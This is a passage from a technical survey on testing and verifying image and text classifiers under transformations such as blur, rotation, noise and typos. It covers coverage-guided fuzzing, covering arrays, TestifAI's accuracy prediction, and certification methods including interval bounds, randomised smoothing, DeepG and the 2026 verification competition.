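According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), *DeepTest* tests networks that steer cars by running a greedy search for combinations of fog, rain, blur, rotation and other changes that activate new neurons. On average, these combinations doubled neuron coverage compared with manual test pictures, and changes in coverage were associated with changes in the car's steering.

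Later programs repeatedly take a picture from a queue, transform it and run the network on it. If the answer is wrong, they record a failure. If the answer is right but coverage has risen, they add the new picture to the queue for further changes, and otherwise they discard it. *DeepHunter* (2018), one such program, has to limit the size of the changes, since very small ones rarely cause errors and very large ones cause meaningless errors. Many programs set this limit with a norm. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) dropped the norm in *FuzzInsight* because a strict norm limit would exclude much of the fog, zoom blur and lighting changes they wanted to test.

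Coverage is a flawed guide for the search because it does not measure errors. The search would keep a brightened picture that activates new neurons, even if the network still labels it correctly. It would discard a rotated picture that brings the network close to an error but activates only neurons that earlier pictures have covered.

Most of the evidence supports this objection. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding given in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of errors on natural images, although coverage rises with adversarial images. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls the empirical evidence on coverage measures generally discouraging.

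Gao and colleagues replaced the loss in Sensei with neuron coverage to compare the two. The resulting networks were almost as robust, within a point on four of the five data sets and three points worse on the fifth, which contains traffic signs. But training took 50% longer because coverage takes more computation. Coverage can guide a search tolerably well, but the loss is faster and requires no theory about what neurons mean.

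Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give the best reason not to dismiss these programs altogether. They take up an earlier finding that coverage-driven search uncovers fewer defects than gradient-based search, but they also found that training on gradient attacks did not repair the defects from coverage-driven search, even when they restricted that search to transformations with a usable gradient. The two searches evidently find different errors, so coverage-driven search is not redundant even if it finds fewer.

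Some newer measures use the network's internal summary of the whole picture instead of single neurons. One, latent space class dispersion, measures how far this summary lies from the average for the picture's class. Vekariya and colleagues compared seven measures on four data sets. A run took about two hours on average with class dispersion, about 19 hours with neuron coverage and more than two days with a finer version of neuron coverage. The failures found were about equally useful for retraining, so class dispersion, the fastest of these three, is the sensible choice.

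The rule for picking the next picture from the queue made a larger difference. Vekariya and colleagues measured the share of starting pictures that led to at least one failure. It was 7% with the rule from TensorFuzz, an early program that favours recent additions to the queue, and 65% with DeepHunter's rule, which favours pictures it has altered less often. A simple cap on the number of changes per starting picture raised the share to 78%. A low share can mean that the program tested most pictures too little, so a tester can't conclude from the absence of failures that the network is robust on those pictures.

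## How are combinations of transformations tested?

Blur, brightness and zoom often change together, as when a lens is out of focus, the sun is low and the object is far away. Testing them together removes much of the advantage of having few parameters. Fixed severity levels require fewer tests than VeriVis's complete lists, but the number of tests still multiplies with each added transformation. With six levels for each transformation, including "no change" as level 0, three transformations require 6³ = 216 tests and four require 6⁴ = 1,296. Each test runs the network on a whole set of pictures, so 216 tests on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures take 2.16 million runs.

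| Transformations | All combinations of levels | Tests with at most two active |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 91 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 171 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 276 |
| 10 | about 60 million | 1,176 |
| 15 | about 470 billion | 2,701 |

The last row corresponds to the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. All these numbers are far smaller than 10^3780, the number of members in a norm ball, but 470 billion tests are still too many to run.

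### The order of the changes

The order of the transformations sometimes matters, but the counts in the table assume that it doesn't. Adding 20 to a pixel value of 100 and then multiplying by 1.5 gives 180, while multiplying first gives 170. Blurring a noisy picture smooths the noise, but noise added after the blur stays sharp. If every order counts as a separate test, three transformations with six levels give 916 tests instead of 216, and four give 18,321.

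Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, used six corruptions, each at a single strength. These can form 1,950 ordered sequences of two to six corruptions, including 30 pairs, and the paper tested 160 of them. Networks trained on each corruption separately performed better on the sequences if they had a separate module to undo each corruption. The comparison gives the modular networks an advantage, because the testers specified which corruptions were present.

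Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried different orders for seven transformations and found that the order hardly affected the steering angles that three networks predicted. The transformations included blur, brightness and rotation but not noise, for which order clearly changes the image.

### Covering arrays

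Engineers who test ordinary software have the same problem with combinations of settings, and they often use a *covering array*. This is a list of tests in which every pair of values of any two settings occurs at least once. Four settings with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Blur | Zoom | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
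| 1 | none | none | none | none |
| 2 | none | mild | mild | mild |
| 3 | none | strong | strong | strong |
| 4 | mild | none | mild | strong |
| 5 | mild | mild | strong | none |
| 6 | mild | strong | none | mild |
| 7 | strong | none | strong | mild |
| 8 | strong | mild | none | strong |
| 9 | strong | strong | mild | none |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of strengths, but any three contain only nine of the 27 possible triples. For example, no test combines strong blur, strong zoom and strong brightness. For three transformations with six levels each, 36 tests cover every pair of levels. A simple way to build them is to number the levels 0 to 5, take every pair of levels for the first two transformations, and set the third to their sum, subtracting 6 if the sum is above 5.

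Covering all triples or larger groups of transformations takes more tests than covering all pairs. If each transformation has six levels, covering every group of t transformations takes at least 6^t tests, so covering all groups of four takes at least 1,296. If there are only four transformations, there are only 1,296 possible combinations, so the covering array must include all of them.

### Do most failures need only a few factors?

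A covering array for pairs finds every failure that two settings are enough to cause. It is a good substitute for testing every combination only if most failures are of this kind, and the evidence that they are comes from ordinary software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied software failures from 1999 to 2004, and its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that most were caused by one or two factors, and all or nearly all by six or fewer. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) concluded that if every fault takes at most n factors to trigger, testing all combinations of n factors is effectively exhaustive, provided each factor has a small set of discrete values. NIST has also developed covering arrays for sequences of events, where order matters.

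A neural network may not follow this pattern. A typical software fault appears when particular conditions hold together, such as an altitude of zero and a volume below 2.2, but a network adds up many contributions. Suppose the correct class scores 10 points above the next highest class, and each of four transformations reduces that lead by 3. Any three of them leave a lead of 1 point, but all four cause an error, which testing every pair and every triple would miss.

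Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore treat the idea as a hypothesis for networks. They used up to ten values for each of seven transformations and, before combining them, discarded any value that alone moved a predicted steering angle by more than 2.5 degrees. A covering array for pairs then needed about 121 tests for most pictures. For one picture, 29 of the 121 tests moved one network's angle by more than 2.5 degrees, and 95 moved another network's angle by more than that. Each change was harmless alone, so the combinations must have caused these failures.

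Chandrasekaran and colleagues see this as initial support for their hypothesis, but the support is weak. A test in a covering array can apply several transformations at once, so a failure doesn't show that two of them were enough to cause it. The experiment also didn't measure how many failures the array missed, which would require running all the combinations.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures on every combination of five kinds of image change and five kinds of text edit, each at four strengths. This gives 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. The text edits included typos, wrong capitals and the kind of errors made by programs that read printed text. One such edit turned "official" into "offlclal" and "been" into "b33n".

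For the two Qwen models in the study, 26 to 29% of the questions that passed every single-change test failed at least one combination. In one example, a mild blur and a few misread letters each left the answer correct, but together they changed it from "Black" to "Brown". Fewer than 0.6% of the combinations failed, an average of at most two or three of the 400 per question, so an average-case measure would miss most of the problem. When Wan and Wang ran the failures again, about 90% recurred, so chance variation in the models' answers explains few of them.

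They then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations for each question:

| Choice of 25 tests | Share of affected questions found |
|---|---|
| Covering array for pairs | 53–57% |
| Strongest version of each image and text change | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | about 80% |

The covering array did worst of the three. It treated the kind of image change, the strength of that change, the kind of text edit and the strength of that edit as four separate factors. A failure that occurs only when a blur of strength 1 is combined with misread letters of strength 2 depends on all four factors, and an array designed to cover pairs of factors may not include that combination. Testing only the strongest changes also missed failures, since 11 to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 of those tests failed at some weaker combination.

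### TestifAI

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, try to predict the results of the larger combinations instead of covering them. Their program runs every test with one or two active transformations and estimates the rest. With three transformations at six levels, the 216 tests divide as follows:

| Active transformations | Number of tests | TestifAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | runs it |
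| 1 | 3 × 5 = 15 | runs them |
| 2 | 3 × 5² = 75 | runs them |
| 3 | 5³ = 125 | predicts them |

The simplest way to predict a network's accuracy under combined transformations is to assume that they act independently and multiply the separate accuracies. Suppose a network gets 90% of the pictures right after a contrast change, 80% after a zoom and 70% after a blur. The predicted accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% for contrast and zoom, and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% for all three.

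Accuracy under combined changes can be very different from an estimate based on each change alone. Suppose three changes, applied separately to the same 100 pictures, cause errors on 10, 20 and 30 of them. If the combination causes errors on exactly those pictures, the network gets 70 right when the errors overlap as much as possible and 40 right when they don't overlap at all. The changes can also interact within one picture. A network may recognize a sign that is faded or blurred but not one that is both, while brightening can cancel an earlier darkening.

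Multiplying the accuracies also counts the network's ordinary errors once for every transformation. One network in the study is right on 82.2% of unchanged pictures. If three transformations had no effect on it, the predicted accuracy would still be 0.822³, or about 56%. Dividing each accuracy by the accuracy on unchanged pictures before multiplying would avoid this.

The tester can check for independence by comparing the 75 measured results for pairs with the products. With 1,000 pictures and a predicted accuracy of 72%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. A measured accuracy of 65% would be almost five standard errors too low, which is strong evidence of an interaction. A chi-squared test combines the 75 comparisons by dividing each difference by its standard error and summing the squares.

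Because interactions are common, TestifAI predicts with a *random forest*, which is a collection of decision trees (here 100). Each tree sorts the tests into groups using questions such as "Is the blur above level 2?" and estimates the chance of a correct answer in each group. TestifAI trains the forest on the individual right and wrong answers from tests with at most two active transformations.

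A tree predicts by averaging results from its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one there. If three strong changes reduce accuracy more than any two, the forest will overestimate the accuracy when all three are combined.

### Early stopping

Skipping the 125 larger combinations reduces the number of network runs by 58%. TestifAI can reduce it further by ending a test before it has used every picture. It runs the pictures in batches of 100 and stops when the accuracies on the last few batches differ by less than 0.005. The accuracy on 100 pictures is always a whole percentage, so under the rule as printed, those batches must have the same accuracy for the test to stop. This is most likely when the network gets nearly every picture right or nearly every picture wrong.

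### Five benchmarks, one of them text

Arif and colleagues tested the method on four image tasks and one text task. Their main experiments used the first three transformations in each row, and another experiment used all four.

| Task | Transformations | Accuracy, unchanged inputs | Fewer network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear | 98.4% | 72.7% |
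| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast | 94.7% | 61.6% |
| Objects in road scenes | shift, zoom, contrast, brightness | 82.2% | 73.2% |
| Traffic signs | darkening, video errors, blur, overexposure | 97.6% | 83% |
| Pairs of questions | synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation | 91.2% | 58% |

In the text task, a language model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The severity level is the number of edits, so level 1 makes one typo and level 5 makes five. For example, "What is the best way to learn Spanish?" could become "What's the besst way to learn Spanish?" through one contraction and one typo. The number of edits is always a whole number, whereas blur levels are points chosen on a continuous scale. In this task, skipping larger combinations saved 58%, and early stopping saved nothing more.

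Arif and colleagues measured the errors by also running all the tests that the forest was supposed to replace. They report that the forest reduces the number of network runs by roughly 60 to 80%, with an error of less than 7% in aggregate accuracy, the average over a group of tests. A user can choose the group with a query such as "zoom above 2, or brightness 5 with blur 1".

The error was larger where all three transformations were at level 3 or above. TestifAI had measured none of these 27 tests, and its estimate of their average accuracy was off by up to 10.9 percentage points. Across all 216 individual tests, more than 90% of the errors were within 10 points. That figure includes the 91 tests the forest trained on, so the share among the 125 unseen tests could be as low as about 83%. The predictions were most accurate for CIFAR-10 and the question pairs, where every error was within 5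 points, and less reliable for digits and traffic signs.

Arif and colleagues also compared their choice of training tests with a random choice. They trained one forest on tests taken in order, starting with those with the fewest active transformations, and another on the same number of tests drawn at random from the whole set. They repeated this ten times for each training size and measured the error on the remaining tests. The ordered choice consistently gave smaller errors, even though the random choice included some of the larger combinations and the ordered choice at first included none. For most tasks, 20 to 30% of the tests were enough for good predictions. With four transformations, the tests with at most two active make up only 13% of the 1,296, and the predictions from them were about as good as with three transformations.

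### What the predictions leave out

TestifAI can give wrong results when three or more transformations have an effect that no pair reveals, as in the example of the shrinking lead. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend running a modest number of tests with three active transformations if a tester suspects such effects. The program doesn't automatically detect where these tests are needed.

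A later program from the same group suggests that the larger combinations are worth testing directly. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations that cause many errors while keeping the input close to the original. They ran all 1,296 combinations of speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation on 10,000 pictures, and kept each combination unless another did at least as well on both counts and better on at least one. Of the 27 that remained, six had three or four active transformations when they measured closeness by structural similarity, and 16 did under a measure that compares whole collections of pictures. For one set of programming tasks, where the changes were typos, capitals, spaces and line breaks in the instructions, 18 of the 24 remaining combinations had three or four active transformations.

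TESTNAV finds these combinations with a genetic search that optimizes for both aims at once. Depending on the task, it had to run between 36% and 89% of all combinations to find the complete set, so it sometimes saved little work. On some of the text and code tasks, a simpler search found them sooner on average. Neither program determines whether a picture with four strong changes is still a valid test.

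TestifAI's scores are also estimates of average-case accuracy, and Arif and colleagues don't present them as guarantees. Like the averages over ImageNet-C, the scores don't show whether the errors always fall on the same pictures. Wan and Wang could check this because they kept the results for each question, but the forest is given only the levels and whether an answer was right.

Arif and colleagues exclude gradient-based attacks from TestifAI's scope because they have no meaningful discrete levels. Imposing levels on a norm ball would not help much. In the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 picture, trying every change to just two colour values would take about 1.2 billion tests, and most would find no errors, because attacks usually change thousands of values at once.

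## Can a network be proved correct on a whole family?

VeriVis proves that a network's answer stays the same by running it on every image in a list, which is impossible for a norm ball or an interpolated rotation. Other verifiers replace the family with a simpler set that contains it, then compute bounds on the network's scores across that set. If the bounds guarantee that the correct class always scores highest, the network is right on every member of the family. Otherwise the proof fails, but the network may still be right, because the bounds may be too loose. The share of test images certified in this way is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

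### Passing intervals through a layer

Suppose a picture has two values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and the l-infinity radius is 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. A small network computes two neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and then a score, s = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.2. It answers "cat" if the score is positive. For the original picture, h₁ is 0.9, h₂ is 0.1 and the score is 0.5.

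*Interval bound propagation* carries the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity through the network. Here h₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. The lowest score that these intervals allow is 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the method can't rule out an error.

But no picture in the ball has that score, because h₁ is 0.7 only when both values are at their lowest, while h₂ is 0.3 only when x₁ is at its highest. The true minimum is 0.1. The intervals give a different value because they don't record that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same two values.

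This loss grows with depth. Suppose one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next computes half their sum and half their difference, which gives back x₁ and x₂. The intervals are now 0.4 wide, although the true ranges are still 0.2 wide. Ten such pairs of layers would make the intervals 1,024 times too wide.

### Linear bounds and splitting into cases

A verifier can keep track of the shared inputs by bounding each neuron with a linear expression instead of two fixed numbers. Between −0.1 and 0.3, the function max(0, z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, so

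h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075.

Substituting this into the score gives s ≥ −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 0.35. The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.1. The answer is therefore "cat" on the whole ball.

The line is exact only at its ends. At the original picture, it gives a lower bound of 0.4 for a score of 0.5, and in a large network such gaps add up over thousands of neurons. If the bounds become too loose, the verifier can split the problem at the bend in the function into two cases, neither of which needs an approximation. When x₁ ≤ x₂, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.6. When x₁ > x₂, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ and the score is at least 0.1.

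Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting on 30 neurons can produce over a billion. *Branch and bound* keeps the number down by splitting only the cases that the linear bounds fail to settle.

### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won the latest annual competition for verifiers. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

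Many of the problems in those totals concern small networks that don't process photographs, such as aircraft controllers, so the totals don't show that verification is nearly solved. The two vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 pictures have at most 76,000 parameters, and their problems use a radius of only 1/255.

Ladner and colleagues also give l-infinity-ball results for six image classifiers, four of which appear below. The classifiers' developers used certified training, which aims to make a network's bounds tight enough for a proof. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel pictures.

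| Data set and radius | Network | Accuracy, unchanged pictures | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wider CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

For the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, worst-case accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%, whereas the RobustBench leader's 73.71% at the same radius is only an upper estimate. At 2/255, the wider network has a lower certified share than the narrower one, but so many of its cases are undecided that it may be more robust.

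### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* avoids the calculation inside the network altogether. It turns the network into a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. The new classifier's answer then stays the same for every change with an l2 norm below

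R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of normally distributed values fall below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The formula works because changing the picture by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the network's wrong answers all lie beyond a flat boundary, and the cloud moves straight towards it. The probability of the right answer then falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). In the example, this probability reaches 50% at a distance of 1.16, so the right answer keeps its majority under any smaller change.

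A radius of 1.16 is more than twice the usual l2 radius for CIFAR-10, and it covers a change of 5 levels to every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture. A 224-by-224 picture has 49 times as many values, so the same radius doesn't cover even a one-level change to all of them.

The tester must estimate pA by sampling. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) draws up to 100,000 random copies of each picture and requires 99.9% confidence. Even if the network gives the same answer on all 100,000, the tester can only conclude that pA is above about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. More noise raises this limit but makes the copies harder to recognise. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must run the network many times for every answer.

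### Why a box around rotated pictures is too loose

The simplest way to certify a rotation is to find the lowest and highest values each pixel takes over the range of angles and give the resulting box to a verifier for norm balls. The box contains every rotated picture, but it also lets each pixel vary independently.

Suppose a white area moves up to two pixels to the right into a black area. The nearest black pixel turns fully white before the next one begins to change. Both pixels range from black to white, so the box includes a picture in which the further pixel is white and the nearer one is black. No shift produces that picture, but the proof has to cover it and similar combinations at every edge. Calculating the box step by step through the rotation formula makes it even looser. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, a 2025 paper on networks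 that steer by camera, notes that such calculations often give loose or uninformative bounds.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead bound each pixel by linear functions of the angle. All the pixels then depend on the same angle, so the verifier can exclude many impossible combinations. Their program, DeepG, works as follows:

1. Rotate the picture by a sample of angles and record the pixel's value at each.
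2. Find the straight line that fits most closely below these values.
3. Calculate how far the pixel could fall below the line between the sampled angles, using a limit on how fast its value can change.
4. Lower the line by that amount, and find an upper line in the same way.

In their example, the angle φ runs from 0 to 45 degrees, or 0 to 0.785 radians. The pixel's value is 0.98 at φ = 0.1, 0.92 at 0.4 and 0.44 at 0.7. The line fitted to these samples is 1.07 − 0.9φ. The pixel's value may fall below this line by up to 0.08, and the calculation has a tolerance of 0.02, so the final lower bound is 0.97 − 0.9φ. DeepG can also divide the range of angles into pieces and fit new lines in each.

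The certified shares below count only pictures that the network classifies correctly when unchanged, from samples of 100 for the smaller networks.

| Network | Range | Accuracy, unchanged pictures | Certified with boxes | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9,618 neurons | rotation, 30° either way | 99.1% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, 9,618 neurons | shifts, 2 pixels each way | 99.1% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
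| CIFAR-10, 45,216 neurons | rotation, 10° either way | 71.2% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 312,000 neurons | rotation, 2° either way | 83.8% | 1.3% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 558,000 neurons | rotation, 2° either way | 40.2% | 77.8% | 82.2% |

For the two largest networks, computing the bounds took about 25 seconds per picture, and the verifier took an average of 528 and 1,652 seconds. Boxes do well on the last network because its training kept interval bounds tight, but that training greatly reduced accuracy. DeepG certified about 76% of all pictures for the network with 312,000 neurons and only 33% for the one with 558,000.

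Training also affects how much DeepG can prove. For two-pixel shifts on MNIST, DeepG certified 12.0% of images for a network with standard training, 46.5% for one trained on random shifts, and 77.0% for one trained on both random shifts and pixel attacks. The remaining looseness in the linear bounds acts like pixel noise, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify.

### Blur along a straight line

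Some transformations need no enclosure. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) define blur and sharpening so that the changed picture is an exact linear function of one parameter. A *kernel* is the grid of weights with which a convolution averages neighbouring pixels. They move its weights in a straight line from "leave the picture alone" at t = 0 to the full effect at t = 1. If B is the operation that applies the full blur, the picture at strength t is

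x(t) = (1 − t)x + tBx.

For example, at t = 0.4 the three-pixel box blur turns the row 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255 into 0, 0, 34, 221, 255, 255. The third and fourth pixels always change by equal and opposite amounts, reaching 85 and 170 at t = 1.

Brückner and Lomuscio add a layer in front of the network that computes x(t), so the only input to the enlarged network is t. If the bounds are too loose for the whole range from 0 to 1, the verifier can split that range into 100 short pieces and check each one. By contrast, halving the range of every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture would create 2^3072 pieces.

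The experiment used a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters and 50 CIFAR-10 pictures that the network classified correctly. The table gives the number of pictures certified for every strength from 0 to 1.

| Kernel size | Box blur | Sharpening | Motion blur (0°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 32 | 46 | 42 |
| 5 pixels | 22 | 43 | 30 |
| 7 pixels | 14 | 40 | 24 |
| 9 pixels | 10 | 40 | 19 |

The verifier took about three to four minutes per picture on average and never ran out of time. For each picture it did not certify, it found a strength at which the network's answer was wrong. These counts are therefore exact worst-case results for the 50 pictures, which attacks and most proofs can't provide. When the strength was limited to 0.2, the verifier certified 44 to 47 pictures for every kernel in the table.

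An earlier method lets each pixel take any value between the lowest and highest in its neighbourhood. When Brückner and Lomuscio applied it to the same network, it certified none of the 50 pictures, even for the smallest kernel. For each picture, the verifier found a combination of allowed pixel values that the network misclassified, but a real blur might not produce that combination.

The straight line makes the blur less realistic. At t = 0.4 with a nine-pixel kernel, the picture is 60% sharp original and 40% heavy blur, which differs from a uniform blur of medium width. A proof for the nine-pixel kernel therefore doesn't cover the five-pixel kernel, and each needs its own run.

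### Smoothing over blur and rotation

Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) can transform an image by several random amounts instead of adding noise to its pixels. It then runs the network on each result and returns the most common answer.

Gaussian blur suits this method because blurring by α and then by β is the same as blurring once by α + β, where α and β are squared widths. If an attacker blurs the picture by α before the classifier adds its own random blur, the only effect is to increase each random amount of blur by α.

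Li and colleagues draw the random blur from an exponential distribution, which never gives a negative amount. If its mean is m, an extra blur of α multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(α/m). Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of the random blurs. The share of wrong answers then stays below one half as long as e^(α/m) is below 50, so α can be up to 3.9 times m. The blurs combine exactly only as mathematical functions, and a program that uses a finite kernel and rounds the results only approximates this.

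Rotations don't combine in this way. Turning a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it once by 30 degrees, because the program interpolates twice. TSS therefore returns to Gaussian pixel noise for rotation and zoom. For rotation, it turns the picture by a series of closely spaced angles and uses randomised smoothing to certify an l2 ball around each result. It then calculates an upper limit on the l2 distance from any rotated picture in the range to the nearest ball's centre. If this limit is smaller than the radius of every ball, the balls cover the whole range.

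The distance calculation doesn't involve the network. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles, with 200 finer steps between neighboring angles, and the calculation took less than two seconds per picture. Smoothing takes most of the time, since each of the 556 rotated pictures may need up to 10,000 noisy copies.

The tests used 500 pictures from each data set, and each share is out of all 500, including pictures that the network misclassifies even when they are unchanged. The last two columns give accuracy under attacks designed for the transformation.

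| Transformation | Range | Certified | Smoothed network, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, CIFAR-10 | squared width up to 16 | 63.6% | 65.8% | 3.4% |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet | squared width up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation, CIFAR-10 | 30° either way | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Rotation, ImageNet | 30° either way | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Zoom, ImageNet | 30% either way | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

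Certification with TSS usually took less than 200 seconds per picture for CIFAR-10 and 200 to 2,000 seconds for ImageNet. TSS uses only the network's outputs, so a larger network adds to the certification time only by making each run slower. DeepG certified 10.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures for the same 30-degree range, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. But its proofs are certain and apply to an ordinary network, while TSS's proofs have a small chance of error and apply only to the smoothed classifier.

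For blur, the smoothed network is far more robust than the ordinary one, and the certified share is close to the accuracy under attack. For rotation on ImageNet, the two networks do about equally well under attack, and for zoom the ordinary network is 13 points better. Smoothing there guarantees a minimum accuracy but makes the classifier worse.

### Moving the camera

A camera that turns or moves changes the perspective, which rotating or zooming a flat picture can't reproduce. Durand and colleagues prove robustness to such movements when the scene is a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway. Two views of a flat surface are related by a *homography*. The pixel at (u, v) in the new view takes its value from the position

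u₀ = (au + bv + c) / (gu + hv + k), v₀ = (du + ev + f) / (gu + hv + k)

in the old one, where the nine coefficients follow from the camera's movement. For ordinary rotation and zoom, the denominator is 1. Here it varies across the picture, because nearer parts of the surface appear larger.

Durand and colleagues bound each pixel as DeepG does, but with two line segments on each side instead of one. They also use a limit on the rate of change that allows for the varying denominator. They tested 100 pictures from each of three data sets, using networks from earlier verification competitions. The table gives the share certified for movements of up to 5 degrees or 1 metre.

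| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilt sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (turn up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turn left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | 53% | 24% | 0% |

A roll is the same as an ordinary rotation of the picture, and it is among the easier movements to certify. The certified share falls quickly as the range of movement grows. For yaw on MNIST, it is 76% at 1 degree, 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10. On average, calculating the bounds took 42 seconds for MNIST and 31 minutes for CIFAR-10, and the proof took another 8 and 41 seconds respectively. For traffic signs, the proof took 89 minutes on average, and 178 of the 600 tests timed out.

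Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue the approach. Its developers had trained it without measures for robustness. The method certified 16% of test pictures for camera movements of 10 centimetres and only 1% for turns of 1 degree.

A picture can go uncertified even if the classifier is right at every camera position, because the linear bounds also include pictures that no camera position produces, and an error on one of those is enough to prevent a certificate. The classifier may therefore fail on fewer than the 84% or 99% of pictures left uncertified. A direct search over camera positions would show how many of these lead to real errors. Until someone runs one, the low certified shares are a reason not to rely on the classifier, but they don't establish that it is dangerous.

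### What a certificate omits

Like the proofs from VeriVis, these certificates are only local. An aircraft's camera records many pictures a second, and each would generally need its own proof.

A certificate also doesn't cover other transformations, even closely related ones. On MNIST, Brückner and Lomuscio certified 36 of 45 pictures for motion blur with a nine-pixel kernel at an angle of 90 degrees, but only 13 at 135 degrees.

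The proof also depends on the formula for the transformation. Durand and colleagues assume a known lens distortion and a flat surface with nothing in front of it, although the formula also holds for scenes with depth if the camera only turns. They have to fill in the parts of the new view that lie outside the original picture, and they use either a black border or repeated edge pixels, neither of which a real camera would record. For a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, they certified 34% of pictures with the black border and 42% with the repeated pixels.

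A detailed three-dimensional model of the scene avoids the assumption that the scene is flat. The competition includes a test of this kind, MetaRoom, for cameras in indoor rooms. The camera movements in it are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and it encodes them as a range of values for each pixel.

Another remedy is to allow for small errors in the formula. TSS can do this by certifying a transformation together with a norm ball around each result. Li and colleagues certified 55.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees, brightness changes of up to 20% and an extra l2 distortion of up to 0.05, compared with 61.4% without the distortion. But 0.05 is a tenth of the usual l2 radius, so this covers only very slight errors.

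Verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner had one. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds at every step, so a score very close to the boundary can fall on the other side when the network runs. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program could check.

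## Does robustness to one family carry over to the other?

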